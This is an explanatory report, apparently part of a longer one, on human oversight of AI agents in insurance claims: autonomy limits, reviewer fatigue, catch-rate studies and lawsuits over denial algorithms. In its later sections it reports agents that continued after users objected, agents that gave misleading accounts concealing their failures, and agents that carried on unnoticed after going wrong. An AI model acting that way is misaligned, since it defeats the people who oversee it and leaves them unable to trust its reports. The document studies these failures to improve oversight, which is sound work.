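An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. If an agent reads claims well in English but badly in other languages, its overall error rate may be low even though customers who claim in other languages get most of the wrong refusals. Referring more of those customers' claims to human reviewers helps only if the reviewers handle them well. Madras and colleagues point out that when a human decision-maker is biased against a group, it may be better to send that person fewer of the group's cases.

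They suggest adding a penalty during training whenever the software and the person together make more errors of a given type for one group than for another. In simulations with inconsistent and biased decision-makers, this made decisions more accurate, fairer or both. But the simulations used partly artificial data, and the method requires the company to know which group each customer belongs to. Insurers often don't record race or disability, sometimes for good reasons.

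The rule treats each case separately, so it undervalues reviews that could expose a repeated error. If an agent misreads an exclusion and refuses 2,000 valid claims of $60 each, customers lose $120,000 in total. A reviewer who catches half the errors would save an average of only $30 per claim, so the rule would not justify a $40 review of any of them. But the first review to expose the misreading would be worth much more than $60, because the company could then reopen the other claims. This is a good reason to send reviewers some cases at random, including ones where the agent seems sure.

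### What insurers already complete without a person

Lemonade's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to American regulators, states that software handled roughly 55% of its claims from start to finish as of 31 December 2025. A claims bot called AI Jim took the first report of a loss 96% of the time, and Lemonade says it can pay a claim in as little as two seconds. AI Jim passes a claim to a person when the claim is outside the bot's authority or raises concern, and it chooses the handler by specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule.

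Lemonade's 55% is close to the 49.7% Allianz reported for pet claims in Germany, so insurers can clearly complete about half of simple claims without a person. Neither figure measures how many of those decisions were right. Lemonade warns investors that its algorithms could lead it to "overpay claims". Its claims fell from 73% of premiums in 2024 to 64% in 2025, which would be surprising if the software were overpaying on a large scale. But better pricing, milder weather and refusing valid claims can also lower that ratio.

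Life insurers have a comparable practice called accelerated underwriting. Software checks sources such as prescription records in place of a medical examination, and healthy applicants with clean records may get an offer without an underwriter reading their file. Applicants who don't qualify usually go through ordinary underwriting, so doubtful cases get a slower and more careful review before anyone is refused.

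Much of this automation does not depend on agents in the sense used here. *保険業界の羅針盤*, a Japanese-language article from Cognizant, a technology company that sells these services, places AI Jim among earlier AI tools that do routine work such as checking documents and eligibility. Cognizant argues that agents could resolve many of the exceptions these tools leave to people, like a defective referral letter.

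That would be useful, but it weakens the evidence from existing systems. Older software completes the easiest half of claims and sends the awkward ones to people. An agent would take on some of those, where p is likely to be higher and the company has little record of how often software makes mistakes. Lemonade's results on the easy half cannot show whether an agent should decide the next tenth of claims.

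The newer agents that insurers describe publicly tend to prepare cases for people. Hippo (2026), an American home insurer, uses a voice agent called Clara to take reports of losses and flag inconsistencies. Other agents review documents and screen for possible fraud, while human adjusters focus on cases that need judgment. Based on its own modelling, Hippo expects its current staff to be able to handle 30–35% more claims.

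Magda Ramada Sarasola, who leads work on insurance technology at the consultancy WTW, thinks claims is one of the few insurance functions where AI is approaching real autonomy. Interviewed in *Why your agentic AI pilots fail to deliver returns* (Snape, 2026), she limits this to standardised, low-complexity risks with clear decision logic, such as some property and motor claims. In pricing, underwriting and reserving, she says the clearest gains come from automation and from helping human experts.

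### Setting the limits

In practice, an insurer cannot estimate all six quantities for every claim, so it uses simpler limits. Krantz lists seven factors for deciding how much human oversight a system needs, including regulatory exposure, the reversibility of the decision and the organisation's experience with AI. Limits based on amount, product, customer and reversibility reflect many of the same factors.

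A cap on the amount is the easiest limit to enforce. If an agent can pay no more than $500, a single mistaken payment costs at most $500, even if the company has badly misjudged p. But 10,000 mistaken payments could still cost $5 million, so the company also needs a cap on the daily total. It needs a limit per customer too, since people who learn about the cap can split a large false claim into several small ones. A payment cap doesn't protect customers whose claims are wrongly refused.

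Limits by product are a rough substitute for p. Food spoiled during a documented power cut leaves little to dispute compared with a back injury. An insurer might therefore let an agent settle food claims but refer every injury claim to a person, even when the amounts are the same.

Customer vulnerability changes L. A $400 loss that annoys one customer could leave another without a month's medicine. The insurer may not know which customer it is dealing with, and asking everyone about their health and savings would be intrusive. It could refer customers to a person when they mention a bereavement, a serious illness or money trouble, but some will never mention such things. Letting any customer ask for a person without explaining why would help those customers.

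Insurers can partly control how reversible an agent's decisions are. An agent that cancels a policy at once may leave a family uninsured that night. If it schedules the cancellation for two weeks later and tells the customer, someone has time to object. The agent then does much less damage even if it makes just as many errors, so delaying its actions is one of the easier ways to extend what it may do.

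The software around the model should enforce these limits. Ramada recommends "deterministic guardrails", meaning fixed rules that produce the same result each time. For example, a payment system that rejects any payment over $500 is a stronger safeguard than an instruction asking the model not to exceed that amount.

### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

Limits need to change as evidence accumulates. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill, so it might settle food claims while still only drafting replies about roof damage. The agent first observes, then writes drafts that a supervisor checks in full, then proposes actions that a person approves, and finally acts alone while people handle exceptions.

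To move up after the first drafting stage, the agent must need fewer corrections than it did three evaluation periods earlier, and its correction rate must be below a set ceiling. If the company has a reliable automatic measure of quality, enough of the agent's work must also pass it. A named person must then authorise the promotion. Demotion needs no approval. The system withdraws autonomy automatically when corrections rise too far or when cases look too different from familiar ones. This difference is sensible because an unnecessary demotion takes some staff time, while a late one can harm customers.

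Taken literally, the promotion rules would never allow an agent that made no mistakes from the start to be promoted, because its correction rate could not fall. More seriously, a low correction rate may mean that reviewers have stopped checking. Weber and Taneja recognise this danger and recommend periodic checks with planted cases. The problem gets worse once the agent acts alone, because people then see few of its ordinary decisions and so can correct few of them. An insurer would have to keep sampling those decisions for the demotion trigger to work. Weber and Taneja, who work for a company developing the system, tested it on a few dozen prompts per condition with another AI model as judge. They did not test whether the promotion rules identify agents that deserve more autonomy.

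A change of model should also reset the process, at least partly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how accurate a prediction had to be before a model was more likely to act than to refer the case. The figure was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Both models are fairly old by now, but an insurer that switches models could still change its referral policy without changing its instructions.

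A lower error threshold requires more evidence. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 10%, an insurer needs about 30 representative cases, carefully reviewed, with no errors. For the 0.07% threshold in the disability example, it needs about 4,500. A large insurer can collect 30 food claims in an afternoon, but few will ever have 4,500 comparable disability refusals, each reviewed well enough to establish the right answer.

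## The view that approving cases one at a time is weak protection

Whether people make every consequential decision or only the doubtful ones, the protection depends on the reviewer paying attention. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) doubt that reviewers can stay attentive. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. They agree that agents need human oversight but argue that overseeing an agent gradually makes people worse at oversight.

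### Why overseers get worse

An agent can take steps that nobody listed in advance, so tests before launch cannot cover every possible mistake. Reviewing the finished output doesn't reveal all of them either. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that someone has to follow the work as it happens.

Catching an agent's mistake takes attention, knowledge of the case and skill at the job. On a disputed injury claim, a handler might have to spot that the agent used an old version of the policy, remember that the customer sent a second medical report, and know enough about back injuries to see why that report matters.

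Long use of automation weakens all of these abilities. The handler pays less attention because the agent is nearly always right and her checks seldom find an error. She knows less about each case because she no longer collects the facts herself. Her skill fades without practice, and a new colleague who has only worked with an agent may never acquire it.

When a person keeps approving an agent's requests, approval becomes a habit and she eventually stops reading them closely. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue". One user in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others in the study checked more or less closely depending on the stakes and the time they had, so checking less is not always careless.

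The number of approvals can be very large. Simplifai (2026), which sells claims software, offers insurers roughly 30 points in a claim at which an agent can stop for a person's approval. If an insurer with 250,000 claims a year used five of these points on every claim, its handlers would have 1.25 million approvals to make a year. Thirty people working full time would each get about 180 a day, or one every two and a half minutes.

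Poor approvals may also make the agent worse. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. If a company counts each approval as a success, a tired handler may reward errors she missed, such as a confident summary that leaves out an awkward medical report. The next version of the agent may then make more of these errors. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as possible but do not claim to have observed it. Weber and Taneja's promotion rule carries a similar risk even if nobody retrains the model.

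Much of the recent evidence in the paper comes from students, essay writers and software developers, and some of it is self-reported, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. Claims work differs from overseeing a coding agent, which may change twenty files while the developer is still reading the first. A claim file stays the same while the handler reads it, so a handler who has lost track can spend ten minutes with the documents if her manager allows it. In an insurance office, lost context is therefore probably easier to recover than lost skill.

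### Bainbridge's control rooms

The core of this argument appears in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses people who supervised automated industrial plants. The designers automated what they could and left the operator to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. But skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so even an experienced operator could be out of practice when an alarm sounded and the job called for more skill than usual.

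Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, industry analyst Fern Halper raises the same concern about AI agents. She argues that agents are taking over junior work, so the people who have to resolve complex exceptions never learn the process behind them.

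Watching was no easier than taking over. Experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log did not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. She called this "an impossible task". A claims handler is in much the same position if an agent flags a fraud pattern across thousands of claims. The handler can judge whether the conclusion seems acceptable, but can't repeat the analysis.

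*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a 2012 reassessment, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that "the ironies are still there".

Bainbridge also observed that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. This is a problem for the view that agents should decide routine cases. Handlers learn what a normal claim looks like from routine claims, so an insurer that sends them only doubtful claims takes away the practice that made them good at judging those.

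### When a reviewer makes a bad system look safe

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, is concerned about officials relying on oversight that doesn't work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require of them. Workload is part of the reason. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule".

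Green argues that these policies nevertheless make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, because the agency can point to a person who will supposedly catch the algorithm's mistakes. When that person misses one, the blame shifts towards them and away from the agency and the vendor. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", as The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* explains. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and the person in an automated system may similarly absorb the blame.

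Green wrote about governments, but insurers gave Imsirovic much the same assurance. Knight compares the signature at the end of a busy review queue to an "autopen", because the company's rules, data and software settings have shaped much of the decision before the reviewer sees it. California's requirement to name the clinician behind a refusal doesn't solve this. If an outdated rule caused the refusal, the clinician may be unable to correct the rule, and the manager who could correct it stays anonymous.

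### Better reviews, or different work for people

People who accept these criticisms can draw different conclusions. Mitchell and colleagues want to keep people overseeing agents and redesign the work around what those people need. They don't think better explanations from the agent would be enough, because explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust, and don't help an exhausted reviewer.

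They also reject the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This argument is only partly convincing. Some users in *Looks Fine to Me* had adapted to some extent, checking more carefully when more was at stake, though other accounts in the study suggest that people can stop checking without noticing.

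Others would have people control the rules, the limits and the exceptions instead of approving cases one at a time. Knight calls this "human in command". In a claims office, managers would write the rule that lets an agent pay for spoiled food up to $500 when power-company records confirm the outage, so the agent would pay Laura without anyone approving the payment. Managers would approve every change to that rule, and handlers would decide claims that fall outside it.

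Knight adds that the company must be able to recreate the facts, rules and recommendation behind any past decision. Otherwise it can show that someone reviewed a claim, but not what the reviewer saw. Knight is writing for a software vendor, but an insurer could hardly correct a bad rule without knowing which claims it had affected.

Some companies are moving in this direction. Cognizant's chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, told TechTarget that the company has people sign off on some agents' transactions but lets agents do more alone as trust in them grows. In some cases, a second agent watches the first and calls in a person. WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026) reports that at a meeting in Dubai, Gabon's digital economy minister, Mark-Alexandre Doumba, also emphasized limits, in the form of permission levels and reversible actions.

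Green would intervene even earlier, before an agency adopts an algorithm. He wants the agency to justify using one at all, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and get public approval. The closest equivalent for a private insurer might be a regulator's review before launch.

One weakness of human in command is that a single bad rule can affect thousands of claims. The people who write the rules also need to understand claims, which they usually learned to do by deciding them. Exceptions would still reach handlers one at a time, so the office would still need good reviews, but far fewer of them. This makes the two proposals easier to combine than they first appear.

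### What a claims office could do

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies and recommend using several together. They don't discuss insurance, but most of the remedies translate easily.

The handler reads the policy, photographs and invoices, then records whether she would pay and how much before she sees the agent's recommendation. If they disagree, she explains which answer she is keeping or asks a colleague. This protects against anchoring, the tendency of a suggested answer to influence a person's own. She needs the original documents, because a summary that omits the second medical report would also mislead her. Simplifai's review screen puts the documents beside the agent's predictions, so the handler would see the agent's answer immediately.

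Like the independent analysis in the Florida bill, this remedy gives up much of the time the agent saves. Bainbridge cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. The remedy makes more sense for a proposed refusal of a disability benefit than for a spoiled food claim.

Before an irreversible step, such as sending a refusal or ending a policy, the software could require the handler to mark the clause and the evidence that justify it. It could also ask "what evidence would change your mind?", one of the prompts that Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Small payments would go through without these checks. If the office adds such questions to every claim, handlers will soon paste in the same answer each time.

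Handlers might rotate between tasks, reviewing agents' files for an hour and then spending an hour on the phone with customers. Bainbridge's half-hour limit concerned displays where almost nothing happens, so an insurer shouldn't treat it as a rule for reading files. The insurer could instead measure whether handlers miss more errors late in a session.

Bainbridge suggested keeping operators in practice by having them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. An insurer could similarly have a handler work on one claim in twenty without AI agents, gathering the facts, deciding, and writing to the customer. Some of these should be easy claims, so that new staff learn what a normal claim looks like. These customers would wait longer unless the office moved their claims up the queue.

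In random re-decision, the office draws a random sample of closed claims, including some that no person ever saw. A second handler decides each one from the documents without knowing the original outcome. Careful handlers can disagree, so a third settles any difference, and the office reopens the claim if the original decision was wrong. This gives an estimate of the error rate that doesn't depend on customers appealing.

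**Monitoring across the portfolio.** Managers compare refusals, payments and complaints by product, region, language and model version. Suppose the refusal rate for water-damage claims rises from 8% to 13% in the week after an upgrade. A handler who approves refusals one by one may find each of them plausible and miss the increase. Someone looking at the totals would see it, and that person needs the authority to stop the agent that day. Dan Leiva, a consultant interviewed by TechTarget, adds that they must be able to do so without penalty.

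The office can also monitor its reviewers. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, reviewers may be paying less attention, or they may have learned which claims are safe. Planting errors tests attention more directly, because the office knows the right answer. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it, so an insurer should plant few errors and make sure none reaches a customer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. Handlers who are praised for disagreeing with the agent will find reasons to disagree. Dropping targets for the number of claims closed may do more good, without surveillance.

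These measures may well not work. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea of an irony, meaning a solution that makes the problem worse, to the usual remedies of human factors, including training, procedures and design. A mandatory checklist, for example, may give a tired handler one more thing to click through.

### Why an individual decision still matters

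Defenders of case-by-case review reply that a person can notice something nobody thought to measure. A handler reading a claim for spoiled food may see that the refrigerator held insulin and phone the customer at once. Green's own article includes examples of staff who overrode an algorithm's errors, so the weakness he describes is not universal. This is a good reason to have people work through some whole cases, but a weaker reason to have them approve hundreds of summaries, which may not mention the insulin.

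Customers may also want a person to hear them. Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors in legal disputes, warns that people could eventually become the weak link in a reliable AI system, but it still considers clinicians essential for understanding patients' values and discussing uncertain outcomes. Someone who has lost a disability benefit may want to explain her circumstances to a person who can change the decision. A reviewer who only reads her file, however carefully, doesn't give her that chance. An insurer could offer a conversation before every serious refusal and still stop requiring a person to approve routine cases.

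The hardest reply to answer is that statistics about a whole portfolio do not make up for an individual's loss. Suppose an insurer refuses 5,000 claims a month, 2% of them wrongly, and a faulty update doubles that rate. Each month, another 100 people lose money they are owed. If the office re-decides 200 randomly chosen refusals each month, it should expect about four errors in a normal month and eight after the update. If eight or more errors triggered an alarm, it would go off falsely in about one normal month in twenty and would still miss the fault in its first month nearly half the time.

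Even when the alarm works, the sample contains only about four of the 100 extra people. The insurer has to find the others and reopen their claims, which will be too late to help some of them. Where a refusal could do that much harm, someone has to check the case carefully before the letter goes out.

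## Do reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of an agent's mistakes, but they often missed more than half in the few experiments that measured this directly. The participants were mostly programmers, employees of technology firms and scientists. There seems to be no comparable experiment with claims handlers or underwriters, and the best field study from an insurer is about an older, simpler algorithm. The best-known cases in American health insurance are still in court.

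### What people and AI achieve together

Before agents, researchers ran many experiments on people working with other kinds of AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. To compare very different tasks, they converted the results to Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

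People working with AI outperformed people working alone by an effect size of 0.64, which is fairly large. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. An insurer that measures its handlers' accuracy before and after giving them an AI tool will see the improvement, but it could easily miss that the tool would have done better alone.

The losses came in decision tasks (−0.27), where participants chose from fixed options, much as a handler chooses whether to pay or refuse a claim. When participants created something, such as a text or an image, the combination gained 0.19, though that could be chance. The result depended even more on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but adding a person made the results worse by 0.54 when the AI was better.

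In one task, people classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they reached 90%. In another, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the software. If so, an experienced handler may well improve on an agent's draft for a disputed back injury. A reviewer checking food claims may make the results worse if the agent judges those claims better than she does.

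Most of these systems were conventional predictive models that current AI has long overtaken, so the study's results on AI's own performance are out of date. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for only generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find the studies and extract the results, and gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone, by 0.35. Hardly any of the studies were in the earlier set, so the pattern has held through a large change in the technology.

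The newer figures call for some caution because the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, and the averages mix speed, accuracy and creative quality. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, which almost none of the older experiments had tried. The researchers warn that this is only an association, but an insurer may get better results when an agent collects the evidence and a handler judges it than when the agent decides and the handler decides again.

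### People checking agents

These averages do not measure the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices. Measuring that requires knowing which outputs are wrong. *Looks Fine to Me*, whose interviewees described becoming "mindless" once an agent had proved reliable, also reports a controlled experiment in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent on six small programming tasks. On two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%), even though the researchers had warned them that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

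When participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of cases. They caught 10 of 36 in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing their earlier results, but they became no better at judging when they were right. Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six people in the first group and seven in the second. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

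A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct result came in between. These samples are very small. If the effect is real, it is a problem for a claims office, where a reviewer might see dozens of correct files between mistakes.

A third of these participants' tasks contained a hidden defect, far more than an insurer would tolerate. Claims reviewers would see fewer errors, and people usually find rare errors harder to spot. But a claims handler with ten years' experience knows claims better than most of these participants knew Python, which would make some of the reviewing easier.

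*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, of an agent that browses the web to complete tasks. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. An agent would make the same kind of mistake if it estimated a repair cost because the invoice was missing.

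In the next study, participants judged answers that the agent had already produced, using three different displays of its work.

| What the reviewer saw | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Written summary linked to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each display came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and it did, because the mistake was in a detail of one step. A neat record of what the agent did may therefore reassure a reviewer without helping her catch mistakes. The researchers then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and those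 who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

People did worse still in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), which followed a person working with a team of agents on scientific experiments. Across three experiments, the person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. Other agents were also looking for errors, so a mistake the person missed may still have been caught. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person could also check whether the results made physical sense. Similarly, a claims handler might notice that a repair bill is far too high for the dent in the photograph, even after the claim has passed every automatic check.

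*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 episodes in which agents went wrong during long tasks. Human review would have had a chance to catch the error in 33% of them, and it was never the most direct safeguard. The figure was 74% for an independent judge that read the evidence the agent had not used, and 43% for checking the agent's beliefs against the actual state of things before it acted. These figures are judgments made afterwards, not results from live use, but they suggest that an insurer should have software recheck the policy and the balance in the system of record just before a payment, whether or not a person has approved it.

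### Whether expertise helps

Much of the older evidence on automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found none. This is the best reason to hope that claims handlers would do better than people in the laboratory studies.

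But experts can still be misled. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about a key threshold. Correct advice led them to correct a wrong judgment 29 times. Because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, the experts must have accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

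Participants from the US Military Academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks less often than members of the public did, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). Training might explain this, or the academy may attract people who are harder to sway.

An agent's quality can also offset the benefit of its reviewers' expertise. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua sets out a formal model in which people make less effort as the AI they oversee improves, because checking it finds errors less often. Suppose an upgrade halves an agent's errors from 20 to 10 in every 1,000 cases, but its reviewers relax and catch only 10% of them instead of 40%. The errors that get through fall only from 12 to 9. The upgrade still helps, but much less than tests of the agent alone would suggest.

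Claims staff notice some errors. TechSpot reports on an analysis by the employment site Glassdoor, which found that 98% of claims adjusters' reviews that mentioned AI were negative. Many adjusters say they have to fix mistakes the tools create. People with complaints are probably more likely to write such reviews, and the reviews leave out errors that nobody noticed.

### An alert for insurance doctors in Chile

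*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Experts* (Alé-Chilet, Atal and colleagues, 2022) measured how an algorithm changed decisions at a Chilean non-profit that insures about 2.6 million workers against accidents at work. A doctor at one of the insurer's clinics decides whether an injury is work-related. If it is, the worker gets full pay for lost days and better treatment.

In November 2019, the insurer introduced a pop-up alert in 25 of its 82 clinics, chosen at random. It appeared when a doctor entered a diagnosis that doctors had usually judged ineligible. The doctors' coverage rate for those diagnoses fell by 3.9 percentage points, or 11%. A panel at each clinic reviews the doctors' decisions, and it reversed them 63% less often when the alert was in use. The panel knew about the trial but not which cases had triggered an alert. Alé-Chilet and colleagues conclude that the alert improved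 the decisions.

That conclusion depends on the panel being right. The panel consisted of the clinic's head doctor, its administrative manager and an assistant, so fewer reversals may only mean that doctors moved closer to the insurer's standard. If the doctor and the panel both wrongly refused a worker, the refusal counted as a success. One of the researchers had also worked full-time for the insurer. The study could not show how often doctors resisted misleading alerts, which is what an insurer most needs to know about a reviewer.

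The effect came mainly from diagnoses that doctors covered only some of the time. Useful information and undue influence should both make the most difference in such uncertain cases, so this pattern doesn't show which one caused the effect. A single sentence on the screen noticeably changed how many workers got full coverage, even though doctors were free to ignore it.

### PxDx and nH Predict

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, faces a lawsuit over a system called PxDx. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of the industry, describes the complaint, which alleges that PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. Cigna is contesting the case. If this is true, doctors approved these denials without any real review, since nobody can read a medical file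 in a second.

UnitedHealth is defending a similar lawsuit that began in November 2023. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, and his estate became the lead plaintiff.

The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool built by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient should need. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used this estimate to deny care that its policies promised. They also allege that the company knew patients won about 90% of their appeals but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's estimate, and staff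 who missed the target risked discipline.

UnitedHealthcare replies that medical directors make its coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that the tool helps staff, patients and families plan care. *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (Minnesota Star Tribune, 2025) reports this reply and a February 2025 ruling by Judge John Tunheim. He held that federal law blocked most of the plaintiffs' claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith.

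Those two claims depend on human review. Becker's reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that UnitedHealthcare's policy documents state that clinical staff and physicians will make the coverage decisions. So the court may have to decide whether physicians who follow the software very closely are still making those decisions themselves.

In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of seven disputed categories, according to Becker's in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Albarazi (2026) reports in *UnitedHealth Must Reveal Nitty-Gritty In Claim Denial AI Case* that they include internal records on whether UnitedHealth designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgment. By August, the two sides were arguing over a late defence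 against the plaintiffs' claim that they had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Neither the order nor the later dispute settles whether the tool or the doctors made the coverage decisions.

### Why the problem carries over to agents

Neither PxDx nor nH Predict is an agent. A reviewer who sees only an estimate of 19 days has nothing to test. An agent could be easier to check in this respect, because it can attach the physiotherapist's notes it relied on.

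An agent's errors can start well before the review. If an agent opens the wrong policy at the start of a claim, it may apply the wrong limit, calculate the wrong payment and give the reviewer a summary that is consistent but about the wrong policy. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of real incidents, counts 38 out of 152 in which an agent carried on through further steps without users seeing that it had gone wrong. In one, an agent from Lovable, a service that builds software on request, wrote a login check backwards, so that it blocked the people it should have admitted. The publishing process didn't catch the error, and more than 170 applications went out with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records.

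Agents may also act before anyone can react, and noticing an error does not always stop it. Among the less autonomous systems in the same collection, the most common failure to intervene was that the user objected and the agent continued anyway, which happened in 25 of 42 incidents. When a handler writes "this is the wrong policy", the software needs to halt the payment as well as record her comment.

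Mitchell and colleagues add that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures. Even an attentive reviewer can't detect this if she works only from the agent's summary.

### A queue of 1,000 recommendations

Suppose an insurer's agents produce 1,000 recommendations a day, and four reviewers each spend seven hours checking them. Together they have 1,680 minutes, or about 1.7 minutes a case. That volume is plausible. Knight describes large health plans whose systems may generate thousands of recommendations a day, and whose reviewers concentrate on the complex ones, scan the rest for irregularities and approve the batch.

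Suppose also that 2% of the recommendations are wrong and that reviewers catch 40% of those, about the rate in *Looks Fine to Me*. They catch 8 of the 20 errors each day and miss 12. Over 250 working days, 3,000 customers get a wrong decision that a person has approved.

Both assumptions may be too optimistic. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) reports that an underwriting agent was 92% accurate in its developers' tests, or 96% when a second AI criticised its work. If 4% of recommendations were wrong and reviewers caught the same share of errors, 24 errors would get through each day. The programmers who caught hidden defects spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed them spent 5.8. Their task included getting the agent to write the code, so these times are not directly comparable with the 1.7 minutes, but 1.7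 minutes is far shorter than either.

Giving every case 10.8 minutes would take about 26 reviewers. At that pace, the four existing reviewers could examine 155 cases a day and let the rest through unreviewed. If the insurer chose those cases at random, they would contain only about three errors, fewer than the eight the reviewers now catch by looking quickly at every case. Slower review would catch more errors only if the insurer could pick out cases where errors are at least two and a half times as common as average.

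Reviewers also change some correct decisions to wrong ones. If they did this to just 1% of the 980 correct recommendations, they would add about 10 errors to the 12 they missed. The insurer would end the day with 22 wrong decisions, compared with 20 without review. Adding a person can therefore make a good system worse, as it often did in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Review could still be worthwhile if the agent's errors did much more harm than the reviewers' errors, but an insurer can't tell whether it is by counting only the errors its reviewers catch.

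### How a firm can measure its reviewers

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, is the easiest figure to collect, but it is also easy to misread. The three insurers in the table below each handle 1,000 recommendations and report an override rate of 0.8%. For simplicity, their reviewers never change a correct decision to a wrong one.

| Wrong recommendations | Share that reviewers catch | Overrides | Errors that get through |
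|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 8 | 0 |
| 20 | 40% | 8 | 12 |
| 80 | 10% | 8 | 72 |

The insurer in the top row has an excellent agent and excellent reviewers. The insurer in the bottom row has a poor agent that hardly anyone is checking, yet its managers could truthfully tell a regulator that reviewers agree with the agent more than 99% of the time. Pressure from managers can also reduce how often reviewers disagree with the agent. Staff who risk discipline for departing from the software's estimate, as naviHealth's reportedly did, will seldom depart from it even when it is wrong.

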